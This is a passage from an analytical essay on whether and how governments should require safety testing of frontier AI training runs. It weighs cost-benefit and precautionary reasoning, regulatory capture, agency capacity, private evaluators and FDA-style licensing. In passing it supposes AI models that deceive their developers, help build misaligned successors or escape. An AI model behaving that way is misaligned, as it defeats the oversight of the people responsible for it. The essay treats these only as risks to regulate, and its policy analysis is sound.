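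| Accident would cost $1.5 trillion | 120 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| State stops only runs that fail two independent tests | 64 | 21 | 5 | +38 |

The testing requirement would be worth its cost if the false-alarm rate fell below 3%. Neither perfect detection nor free testing would be enough to justify it. Wrongly stopped projects cost five times as much as testing, so developers who complain about the price of testing are focusing on the smaller cost.

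In the last row, a run is stopped only if it fails the same imperfect test twice. Only the 5% of runs that fail the first test need the second, so the extra testing adds just $1 million per run on average, and it removes nearly all the false alarms. Stopping a run after one failure, as the original rule does, gives up $2 billion to avoid an expected loss of $1.6 billion. After two independent failures, the chance is about 2.5% and the expected loss is $25 billion, so stopping the run is well worth the $2 billion.

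The size of the worst case matters as much as the false-alarm rate, and it is easier to manipulate. If the accident were human extinction, the deaths of eight billion people, at $10 million a life, would come to $80 quadrillion. Even the single test with its 5% false alarms would then be worth requiring if the chance of extinction were above about 1 in 530 million, so the choice of worst case largely determines the answer. The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner suggested in *Catastrophe* (2004) that analysts can work backwards from what a society spends on preventing a disaster to the probability that the spending implies. This makes people state the probability their position depends on, though it doesn't estimate the actual one. Someone who opposes the single test in the sample run has to believe that the chance of an accident is below about 1 in 6,700.

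### When nobody knows the odds

If the chance of an accident were 2 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the single test would gain $40 million instead of losing $40 million. Nobody can tell those two probabilities apart for a real training run. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight separated risk, where people know the odds, as they do at roulette, from uncertainty, where they don't. Frontier training is much closer to uncertainty, so a calculation that depends on the fourth decimal place of a probability is a poor guide.

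The precautionary principle is a family of rules for such cases. A mild version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference on the environment. It holds that a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Applied to AI, it would counter the argument that the state must do nothing until scientists agree about the danger. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists and activists issued in 1998, goes further and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. A frontier developer could hardly ever meet that burden with present tests.

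Maximin, Rawls's rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, is more exact, and it ignores probabilities. In the sample run, the worst outcome of doing nothing is a $1 trillion accident. The worst outcome of testing is the same accident plus the $20 million bill, because the test misses a fifth of dangerous runs. The worst outcome of a ban is the loss of $2 billion. Under maximin, a ban is therefore the best option, and testing is slightly worse than doing nothing. People who defend mandatory tests by pointing to the worst case are relying on maximin, which doesn't support testing.

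The economist John Harsanyi attacked the maximin rule in 1975 with the example of someone in New York who has two job offers, a dull one at home and a much better one in Chicago that requires flying there. Because the plane might crash, someone following maximin would stay in New York however safe the flight is.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner replied in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that maximin is reasonable in a narrower set of cases. Drawing on Rawls, he limits it to decisions in which people have no reliable estimate of the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and could face outcomes they can hardly accept if they choose another option. He adds that the feared outcomes must be realistic, since otherwise anyone could block any project by imagining a disaster. The traveller's choice doesn't meet these conditions, because the odds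 of a crash are well known and the traveller cares about getting the better job.

A training run that might lead to extinction clearly has an unacceptable worst case. The accident in the sample run may not be unacceptable, because $1 trillion is only about 3% of what the United States produces in a year. The condition about gains is harder to satisfy. A healthy person in a rich country might give up the benefits of the next model without much regret, but someone with an incurable disease might not. The realism condition also depends on probability, since calling an outcome realistic means judging that it isn't too unlikely. This is a weakness in a rule meant for cases without probabilities, though such a rough judgement is far easier to make than telling 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000.

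Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, is more sceptical. In *Maximin* (2020) he argues that regulators who follow the maximin rule usually make people worse off, but he accepts the rule under some conditions. When the worst outcome is fairly likely, or so terrible that even a tiny chance of it outweighs the cost of prevention, ordinary cost-benefit analysis would give the same answer. He also finds the rule attractive when the distribution has "fat tails", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones, and when nobody can assign probabilities at all. Even then, he hesitates if removing the danger would be very expensive or would give up very large gains. He notes that a new technology may offer a small or unknown chance of a miracle as well as of a catastrophe.

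Sunstein is hesitant about precaution when both the dangers and the benefits could be enormous, as they could be with frontier training. Neither writer's conditions clearly justify banning it. But a $21 million precaution on a $1 billion project gives up very little, so Sunstein's reservation hardly applies to it.

### The dangers of delay

Sunstein's best-known objection to a strong precautionary principle, from *Laws of Fear* (2005), is that it forbids every course of action, including the precaution itself. Stopping a training run could delay a medicine, leave hospitals without a tool for repairing their software, or let a less careful developer get ahead. If the sample run's accident would kill 100,000 people, the single test prevents eight deaths per run on average. A delay that caused nine deaths by holding up a treatment would do more harm than the test prevented.

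Foreign competitors can weaken the case further. Suppose half of the dangerous projects the state stopped went ahead in another country. The test would then avert only $40 million of harm, and even the version with 1% false alarms would merely break even. If the foreign developer were more reckless, the requirement could increase the danger.

Defenders of precaution answer that waiting is usually reversible. A developer that postpones a training run can carry it out next year with better safeguards, but nobody can take back a model's weights once thieves have copied them. When people expect to learn more, keeping their options open is worth some sacrifice. This is a good argument for a pause only if someone uses the time to investigate. Some losses from delay are also permanent, since a patient may die in the meantime and a careful company may never regain its lead.

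In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because so many future lives depend on survival. This argument will persuade only those who give full weight to the lives of people who may never exist, and it would justify almost any delay that reduced the risk at all.

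A more modest reply is that critics of precaution who demand proof of danger before the state acts should hold their own predictions to the same standard. A prediction that the next model will cure a disease, or that a rival will train it anyway, is about as speculative as a prediction of disaster. The objection that regulation delays benefits is also much stronger against bans than against tests, because a three-week test delays the medicine by three weeks.

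### Inspecting where the danger is greatest

Regulators have few people who can examine a frontier model, so they have to choose which projects to examine. Under risk-based regulation, duties increase with the likely harm, and inspectors spend most of their time where it would do the most good.

Suppose companies plan 100 training runs in a year. Five have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a trillion-dollar accident, the other 95 have a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the regulator has enough staff to examine five. If each examination prevents 80% of the danger, examining the five riskiest runs averts $4 billion of expected harm, while examining five at random averts about $240 million. Targeting makes the same staff almost seventeen times as effective, and it spares most of the safer projects an examination.

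The gain from risk-based regulation disappears if officials rank projects badly, and they have to rely on the same uncertain forecasts that make the cost-benefit analysis unreliable. Companies in the lowest category may also grow careless once they know they won't be inspected. A regulator can reduce both problems by inspecting some projects at random, which would also show whether the ranking was accurate.

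In *What They're Saying*, Lori Trahan's office describes the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced with Jay Obernolte, as a "tiered, risk-based" framework. But the tiers depend on revenue and spending, so the bill uses a company's size as a proxy for the danger it creates. The official who adjusts the thresholds must aim to include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest. Size is a reasonable proxy while only rich companies can train the most capable models, but it will become less accurate as training gets cheaper.

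### Regulating the run, the model, the use or the company

Training runs first attracted regulators because they seemed easy to find and rank. Caputo (2025) explains that officials could track the computing resources, use scaling laws to predict roughly what a run would produce, and place the burden on a few large companies able to bear it. Caputo also saw growing evidence that progress through pretraining was ending, which looks premature given how fast OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen since early 2026. Compute thresholds have nevertheless become poor predictors of capability.

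Regulating individual models would tie a company's duties more closely to what it has built. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that this still misses dangers that come from combining models. A developer might have a highly capable agent that has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that does. Each could be fairly safe alone but might not be when used with the other. Hundreds of small models working together could also be more dangerous than one large model that a law covers. Some threats involve no model at all, as when a spy steals a powerful new training method or an employee sabotages the company's safety systems.

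Lawmakers could avoid technical proxies by covering any model that shows a dangerous tendency, such as deceiving its developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such tendencies. The law would also apply only after someone had found the danger, and they think much of the value of regulation at this stage comes from gathering evidence before then.

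If lawmakers regulated uses instead, developers could train what they liked and the law would control what customers did with the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan's chief example is Texas's House Bill 1709, which legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments whenever an AI system made a decision that materially affected someone's access to jobs, loans or other important services. Read literally, the bill might have applied to a firm that advertised a vacancy on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Such a law burdens far more people than one that regulates developers. It also applies too late to address the dangers of training, and a customer has little chance of detecting deceptive behaviour that a model learned before it was sold.

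Ball and Ramakrishnan would therefore regulate the company. Their sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. The firm in the sample run would qualify before training began if it planned to spend anything on research beyond the run itself. Ball writes elsewhere that the law could cover the company's research practices and all of its models, including those it uses only internally.

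They compare bank regulation with drug regulation. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a manufacturer's actions rarely make a pill more dangerous after it has left the factory. Banks need continuous supervision, because a failure in their procedures can make a sound product risky overnight. AI developers resemble banks in this respect. If attackers find a way around a model's safeguards, or if a misaligned model helps to build its successors, the danger spreads well beyond the product the inspector approved.

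This is a strong argument about whom the law should cover, but regulators may still need to make decisions about particular projects. Bank supervisors also examine individual transactions, and a company with excellent procedures may still propose an unusually dangerous run. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave room for duties that concern individual models and take no position on how strict the duties should be. Their trigger also has a gap, because it would miss a developer that spent $900 million on one reckless project. Lawmakers could use company spending to decide who must comply, examine particular runs where the danger seems greatest, and rely on general law for ordinary uses.

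### What the FRONTIER Act counts as acceptable

Whichever target lawmakers choose, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The FRONTIER Act, now before the U.S. House of Representatives, is unusual in defining this. Under the bill, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining risk, taking into account the probability and magnitude of both.

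This is a consequentialist standard. If one of the bill's licensed verifiers applies it by multiplying the probability of each harm by its size, the sample run passes, with $2 billion in benefits against $100 million in expected harm. It passes even after failing a test, which raises the expected harm to $1.6 billion. A model with $200 billion in benefits could carry almost a 20% chance of a trillion-dollar accident and still be acceptable. The bill doesn't require this method, and a verifier could give extra weight to disasters from which society might not recover, but the definition doesn't require that either.

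A rights theorist would reject weighing the benefits against the risks at all. The benefits go mainly to the company and its customers, while strangers bear much of the danger, and on this view one person's profit can't justify endangering another who hasn't agreed to it. The standard also lets a developer impose more risk simply because its product is more lucrative. Contractualists would similarly object that if 200 million customers each gained $10, their combined benefit would offset an expected loss of 200 lives, although no customer's claim to $10 is nearly as strong as anyone's claim not to be killed.

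Consequentialists also have reason to object. The definition compares a model's total benefits with its total risk, whereas a proper cost-benefit analysis determines whether each further precaution is worth its cost. The two-test rule would gain $38 million per run, but a developer whose model's benefits already exceeded its risks would not need to adopt it. Catastrophic risk also covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage, which doesn't include falling share prices. The bill sets no minimum for benefits, so the comparison could include every small convenience a model provides but leave out ten accidents that killed 40 people each.

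The developer's precautions must be adequate to "ensure" that the benefits outweigh the risk, and the word "ensure" could make the standard much stricter. If a verifier thought the chance of an accident was probably 1 in 10,000 but couldn't rule out 1 in 100, the expected harm might be as high as $10 billion, and nobody could be sure that $2 billion of benefits outweighed it. Read this way, the definition puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, much as a strong precautionary principle does, but the bill doesn't say how sure the verifier must be.

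The bill's emergency power differs from its ordinary standard because the Secretary of Commerce doesn't have to weigh a model's benefits before suspending work on it. The Secretary need only find a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", so a model could in principle satisfy the verifier and still be suspended. Rights theorists should prefer this test, since no amount of profit can justify an exemption from it. Legislators could apply the same idea to the ordinary standard by capping the risk that any developer may impose, as some safety rules for other technologies do, and letting verifiers weigh benefits only below the cap.

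The bill also lets the developer make the first judgement about whether the benefits of releasing a model justify the risks. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that companies have a strong incentive to release risky models. Verifiers would check the developer's judgement, but they need to report only every six months unless new information prompts an earlier report. A developer could therefore sell a dangerous model for months before anyone outside the company formally disagreed with its judgement.

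## Whether governments are competent to judge

Letting an official judge first would help only if the official could judge better than the company. The philosopher Jason Brennan, who also defends compulsory vaccination, thinks incompetence alone can make coercion unjust. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines a jury that convicts a man without listening to the evidence. The state has no right to punish the man on that verdict, even if he is guilty. Brennan applies the same principle to any decision that the state imposes by force and that seriously affects people's lives. By that standard, an agency that stopped a $1 billion training run because of test results it didn't understand would wrong the developer, even if the run were dangerous.

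The principle applies to each decision separately. An agency might easily tell whether a test network is connected to the internet, yet have no idea whether a planned model will learn to deceive people. Its ignorance about deception would be no reason to keep it from checking the network.

### What Hayek thought officials could not know

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the best-known reason to expect officials to judge badly. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued that much of the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among millions of people who each know only their own circumstances. If a source of tin dries up, the price rises and manufacturers use less of it, though few of them know why. No planner could gather all those facts in time to do as well as people responding to prices.

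Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, grants this "Hayekian point" and says it is one reason regulation is often ineffective and burdensome. He adds the Collingridge dilemma, which is that people often can't foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. In 2023 and 2024 he thought laws written in advance would probably miss the real dangers, so his company asked only for disclosure. He now thinks the dangers are clear enough for binding tests.

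Hayek's argument is very effective against the FRONTIER Act's definition of acceptable risk, which requires someone to compare a model's benefits with its dangers. Many of the benefits will come from uses that customers haven't thought of yet, so no verifier can add up the benefits beforehand.

Hayek's 1945 argument that planners lack the knowledge carried by prices works less well against a government judgement about danger alone. The price of tin carries information because people who want tin have to pay for it. Nobody pays strangers for the risk that a training run imposes on them, so the developer has no price that reflects the size of that risk. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek wrote that factory smoke and noise harm people who never agreed to bear them, and that such cases need "some substitute for the regulation by the price mechanism". He would also let the state ban certain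 poisons or require special precautions in their use, provided the gains exceeded the social costs. Even in the 1945 essay, he allowed that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge available, though somebody would still have to choose the experts.

Hayek worried more about official discretion. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he accepted that the state might reserve some occupations for qualified people, as long as anyone who met the published conditions had a right to permission that a court could enforce. A requirement to get approval before training an AI model could meet that condition if it listed the necessary security measures, but not if an official weighed up each project's prospects.

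### Capture by the regulated companies

Officials who know enough to judge may still favor the companies they regulate. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A few companies with a great deal at stake will lobby hard, while each member of the public has too little at stake to notice. In the sample run, the test saves each American about 24 cents on average, but a company whose project failed the test could lose $2 billion. Stigler thought industries particularly valued the power to keep out competitors. His example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American air routes and had not let in a new major airline since 1938.

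Critics of AI companies make the same accusation. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and that the resulting state laws were damaging start-ups. Amodei replied publicly that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 spared companies with less than $500 million in revenue. That answers the charge as far as customers are concerned, but the firms Anthropic might gain from burdening are those that want to train rival models.

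In its federal blueprint of June 2026, OpenAI promises to reduce risk "without locking today's industry structure into law". Khan (2026) replies in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line critique of the blueprint, that OpenAI asserts this protection without designing a way to provide it, and that the audits and evaluations would impose a cost on start-ups just as they try to join the frontier. The size of that burden depends on where legislators set the threshold for testing and who pays. A $20 million test adds 2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $100 million one.

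SB 1047 doesn't fit the accusation well, because OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill. But a company can oppose a law and still try to shape it once it looks inevitable, and the test is the easiest part to shape. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the government would develop its testing methods with the companies it tests. Khan points out that an agency free to update its own standards is always open to influence from whoever knows most about the technology. She proposes ordinary administrative procedure as a remedy, with officials publishing proposed changes, taking comments from everyone and giving reasons for their decisions.

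### What an agency can afford to examine

The American agency that would probably do the judging is tiny. It began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and was renamed again in 2026 as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reports from earlier in the year gave $15 million, which IFP, a think tank, explains included half of a $10 million loan spread over the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, which have now ended.

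At that rate, the sample run would cost as much as the centre receives in a century. Inspectors don't need to spend as much as developers, but they need staff. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so $10 million would pay for 28 and leave nothing for computing. It estimates that the centre needs $26 million a year for basic work and $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. The White House requested $27 million for 2027.

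Britain has gone much further. Its AI Security Institute has £66 million a year (about $89 million), more than 100 technical staff, priority use of public supercomputers and access to leading models before release. The government announced another £120 million for it in October, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 employees in 2025, but they also work on research funding, industrial policy and the rest of the AI Act. The office was hiring contractors to help it assess the most capable models.

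The British institute is the best evidence that a state can build competence within a few years. Its tests show that, since late 2024, the hacking tasks that leading models can be relied on to finish have been getting twice as long every five months, as Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update*. Few companies would have had much reason to publish that. The institute has also made serious mistakes, including a test that let a model affect real organisations. It relies on companies' cooperation for access, which may be harder to keep if it becomes their regulator. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as following a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. A law could give the institute a right of access, but most frontier developers are American, so the British government has little authority over their training runs even though it is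 the government best able to judge them.

Building competence also tends to bring the regulator closer to the industry. The British institute's chief technology officer used to lead OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first test the American centre produced with a private partner. The partner was Scale AI, which sells testing and evaluation to governments and companies. Meta, which develops frontier models, bought 49% of Scale in 2025.

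The test has 600 questions about chemistry that can be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject and Scale kept the questions secret so that developers couldn't train models on them, which is a sensible division of labour. But the work was slow, and the partners published the test 20 months after announcing their agreement in February 2025. If models had improved at chemistry as fast as the British institute found they improved at hacking, they would have been able to handle chemistry tasks sixteen times as long by the end of that period.

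The American centre also has problems that money would not fix. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, and the next one resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its reports on models, and two former officials told ABC News that its staff had been asked to report informally to the White House. The administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Some people think this will bring the centre more influence and perhaps more funding, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to know whether a verdict reflects the evidence. A House committee has approved a bill to write the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would at least make the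 centre harder to abolish quietly.

A small agency weakens even a strict law. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the centre would have to evaluate each frontier model before release, but it couldn't block one, and the developer could go ahead if the centre missed its deadline. Suppose companies planned twenty training runs a year and an agency could properly examine only five. If a missed deadline counted as approval, fifteen runs would go ahead unexamined. If it counted as refusal, fifteen runs would be waiting after one year and thirty after two, whether or not they were dangerous.

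Fees could close the gap. A 0.5% fee on twenty $1 billion training runs a year would raise $100 million, the minimum annual budget that *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) recommends for the centre. Congress should set the fee in advance and collect it whatever the agency decides, because an agency that earned more by approving more runs would have an incentive to approve them.

### Evaluators paid by the companies they examine

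Legislators could instead license private evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. Private firms can pay higher salaries than the civil service, and Sexton thinks they might also limit the White House's influence. But the developers would pay them, so they could end up approving whatever they are asked to test. With only about five frontier developers to work for, an evaluator that lost one client might lose a fifth of its income.

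Anthropic calls a related danger "evaluator shopping", in which a company looks for the evaluator that will ask least of it. This would do damage even if every evaluator were honest. Suppose each one has an 80% chance of catching a dangerous run, and their errors are independent. A developer that hired three and showed the government only the best result would have a 49% chance of getting a dangerous run approved, or 67% if it hired five. A regulator that orders repeated tests can see all the results, but it wouldn't know about tests the developer had arranged and not disclosed. The simplest remedy is to make developers register every evaluation before it starts and file the result whatever it is.

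Anthropic proposes several others. A government agency could rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their published reasoning, and assign highly rated ones to developers at random when the stakes are high. The industry could pay into a common fund so that no evaluator depended on a single client. Evaluators would disclose their financial interests and might have to wait before taking a job with a developer. They would be free to publish nearly anything except confidential information, which is more freedom than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's August report subject to a possible veto.

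Some of these remedies have worked elsewhere. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which some factories were randomly assigned auditors paid from a central fund. Other staff repeated a sample of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned bonuses for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

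Random assignment and a common fund would be easy to copy for AI. Repeat measurements would be harder, because no instrument can measure the true risk of a training run the way a second inspector can remeasure the same chimney. Evaluators could still check one another on narrower questions, such as whether a model can complete a particular attack. Khan suggests that with so few developers, a government team might be both faster and more independent than a new private industry. That seems right if Congress funds the team and protects it from the White House. Otherwise, randomly assigned private evaluators are the safer choice.

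### Training in other countries

Even a perfectly competent agency can stop only the training runs its government has power over. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how soon others catch up. For each open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

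Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch AI researcher Barry, finds a longer gap for hacking ability. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between training runs could be larger than the gap between releases.

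If the United States refused to let anyone train a more capable model and Chinese developers kept up their pace, an equally capable Chinese model might be available to download within about three months of when the American one would have come out. Chinese developers might slow down without a more capable American model to learn from, but nobody knows by how much. A three-week test would use up less than a quarter of a 93-day lead, while a three-month refusal would use up nearly all of it.

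An American requirement would still do a good deal on its own. It would reduce the chance that an American model escapes or is stolen, regardless of what anyone in China does. It would also cover Amazon's open model, although Washington considered banning open weights and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). Because American companies lead, tests of their models could show what freely downloadable models will be able to do some months later. If testers found that a new model could break into hospital networks, hospitals would have those months to fix their software. This benefit comes from testing and sharing the results rather than from refusing permission, but the centre that should be sharing them has stopped publishing.

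### When nobody knows

Defenders of regulation reply to Hayek that developers are ignorant too, and METR's reviews support this. Hayek argued for leaving decisions to private people because he thought they know things the planner doesn't. The developers' ignorance therefore removes one reason for trusting them, but it doesn't make officials any wiser. Developers also stand to profit from going ahead.

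Officials lack some information that companies could give them. IFP observes that companies keep much of what they know about frontier models secret because of competition. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos to selected users in the spring of 2026, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to it. Requiring companies to hand over test results and give inspectors access would address this problem directly, and officials don't need to understand a model fully before they ask for the records.

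Another reply is to put the burden of proof on developers. The state would no longer have to show that a training run was dangerous, only decide whether the company had made a convincing case that it was safe. Finding a hole in an argument is usually easier than constructing one, so this demands less of officials, but they would still need to tell a sound safety case from a merely polished one. If they couldn't, they would have to approve every run or refuse every run. Refusing twenty safe runs a year, each worth $2 billion, would cost $40 billion a year.

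Officials need less expertise if the law limits the questions they decide. In one version of Anthropic's framework, the agency could act if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, had a conflict of interest, or got too little time or access, or if the evaluator or developer found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own estimate of the risk. A competent civil servant can establish that a report is missing or that a company refused access. The evaluator would decide the harder question of how dangerous the model is. The state would then have to be good at choosing evaluators, and Hayek thought the difficulty would end up there.

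## Testing and licensing in other technologies

Governments have long had to choose experts and act on their advice when licensing medicines, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Advocates of mandatory AI testing often take one of these regimes as a model. But the regimes differ in what an applicant must show, who judges the evidence, what the applicant can't do before approval, and whom the rule protects. Drug law mainly protects the people who take the drug, while a rocket licence protects people not involved in the launch. Training a frontier model is more like launching a rocket than selling a drug, because much of the danger falls on outsiders and can arise before the developer has anything to sell.

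### Drug trials

In May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said some new AI models should be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). The executive order President Trump then issued was much milder. In it, he asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess a frontier model before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026).

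The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has a 30-day rule, but it applies much earlier. A company must send the agency an application describing the planned trial before testing a new drug on people. The regulation in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* bars anyone from giving the drug to a human subject until 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency agrees sooner. The FDA can also block the trial by imposing a clinical hold. This is the closest thing in drug law to a gate on AI training, because it controls an experiment rather than a sale.

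Drug trials usually have three phases, and eCFR's *Phases of an investigation* gives typical sizes. In phase 1, researchers give the drug to between 20 and 80 people to learn how the body handles it and what side effects appear as the dose rises. Phase 2 involves at most several hundred patients and tests whether the drug works. Phase 3 involves several hundred to several thousand people and provides the evidence for weighing benefits against risks. The company then applies for permission to sell the drug, and the law requires the application to include full reports of the studies on safety and effectiveness, according to Counsel Stack's *New drugs*.

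The FDA can refuse to approve a drug if there is too little information to tell whether it is safe, even without proof that it is dangerous, according to the regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile. BioPharma Dive reports that the agency will now generally require one main trial instead of two, its official standard since the 1960s, though many recent drugs had already reached the market with one.

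Testing in stages limits the damage from a mistake. If a drug harms the liver, a trial can reveal this in 40 volunteers before four million patients take it. Checkpoint testing applies the same idea to training. But even a large trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect kills one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has a 74% chance of including no cases. Regulators can tolerate this because the deaths happen one patient at a time, and the FDA can withdraw the drug after the first few. Withdrawing an AI model would not help if its first serious accident were catastrophic.

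### Delay and the right to take a risk

Critics of the FDA complain that patients die waiting for it to approve drugs. Out of Control's *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* gives the example of propranolol, a heart drug that the FDA approved in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve for high blood pressure until 1978. The article cites estimates that delays to this type of drug caused thousands of deaths a year. It also says the public blames officials when an approved drug kills someone but seldom notices deaths caused by delays.

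Opponents of AI licensing wrote the article, and its figures depend on guesses about how many patients would have received the drug and survived. But the incentive it describes is real, and an AI regulator would have the same reason to be too cautious. In the sample run, a single test failed a cost-benefit analysis because of wrongly stopped projects. The article is less convincing when it contrasts the 10 to 15 years needed to develop a drug with AI models that last 10 to 15 months, because the longer figure covers everything from the drug's discovery to its registration. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the required experiments rather than from the agency's decision.

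The philosopher Jessica Flanigan would object to the FDA's veto even if the agency were quick. She argued against compulsory prescriptions in *Three arguments against prescription requirements* (2012) and extended the argument to the approval of new drugs in a 2017 essay for Cato Unbound. Roberts retells her main example in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate* (2020). Frida has diabetes and refuses the insulin her doctor recommends, preferring diet and exercise. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise, but Karl wants insulin. The law respects Frida's choice but blocks Karl's, although both are making decisions about their own bodies and accepting the risks themselves.

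Flanigan would therefore end compulsory testing before sale. The FDA would still test drugs and publish the results, but patients could ignore its advice. She thinks the harm from regulation is in one way worse than the harm from drugs, because informed adults can consent to a risky drug but "no one consents to the dangers of drug regulation".

This is a good argument about risks that people choose for themselves. It would support letting an adult use a released model that sometimes gives bad medical advice. It does not extend to risks for third parties, and Flanigan doesn't claim it does. Roberts notes that Flanigan accepts limits on self-medication when it harms others. A reply to her essay in Cato Unbound gives the example of tuberculosis patients, whom the state may hold against their will to keep them from infecting others. A published certificate lets Karl avoid an uncertified drug,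 but it doesn't help someone in Kenya avoid the risks of an uncertified training run in California.

Drug law also protects people from risks they didn't agree to take. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide injured thousands of children whose mothers had taken it while pregnant. The disaster helped persuade Congress to strengthen the FDA's powers in 1962.

### Where the drug model fits AI badly

Carpenter and Ezell think the FDA's two main powers, regulating experiments and approving drugs, work well together. Companies follow the agency's rules for experiments because they will later need its approval, and a company with more drugs in development has a reason to stay on good terms with it. Frontier developers would have a similar reason, since they release new models every few months.

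The other conditions for the FDA's success are harder to reproduce. A drug is a particular molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. A model's behaviour can change when someone trains it a little further or connects it to new software, so a regulator would have to decide which changes make it a new product. Reports about dozens of slightly different models are also harder to combine than the experiences of thousands of patients who all took the same drug.

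A drug that fails its trials also does little harm in storage, whereas a model that fails its tests can still be dangerous if someone steals it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether regulators should have to approve large training runs as well as releases. The risk of theft is a reason to depart from the FDA model, or at least to give its rule about the first human dose more weight than its rule about sale.

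Drug regulators also know which harms to look for. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and can say how often it occurs and how it usually develops. Nobody has comparable knowledge of the harms from frontier AI. Testers can try to provoke bad behaviour, but they tend to try what they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that American regulators ran on mortgage companies before the 2008 financial crisis. The tests didn't include a large enough fall in house prices, so the companies looked sound.

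Enforcement takes many people. American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and no AI regulator has anything close to that number. Even the FDA has trouble getting companies to do what they promised. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to conduct follow-up studies.

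These obstacles don't prove that approval regulation can't work for AI. The FDA took decades to acquire its present powers. A 1906 law let federal officials inspect drugs and remove bad ones from the market, but not block new ones. Congress required review before sale in the 1930s and proof of effectiveness in 1962. Meanwhile, statisticians and cancer researchers worked out how to run reliable trials. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators could learn enough from lighter AI rules, such as incident reporting, to design stronger ones.

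They also see the weakness in this plan. Congress learned from disasters that killed or injured limited numbers of people, but if the worst AI accident comes early, a country that waited to learn from it may not be able to act on what it learned.

### Aircraft, and why cars are a poor example

An airliner can't carry paying passengers until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets detailed standards for structural strength, controls and many other features, which exist mainly to protect the people on board. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

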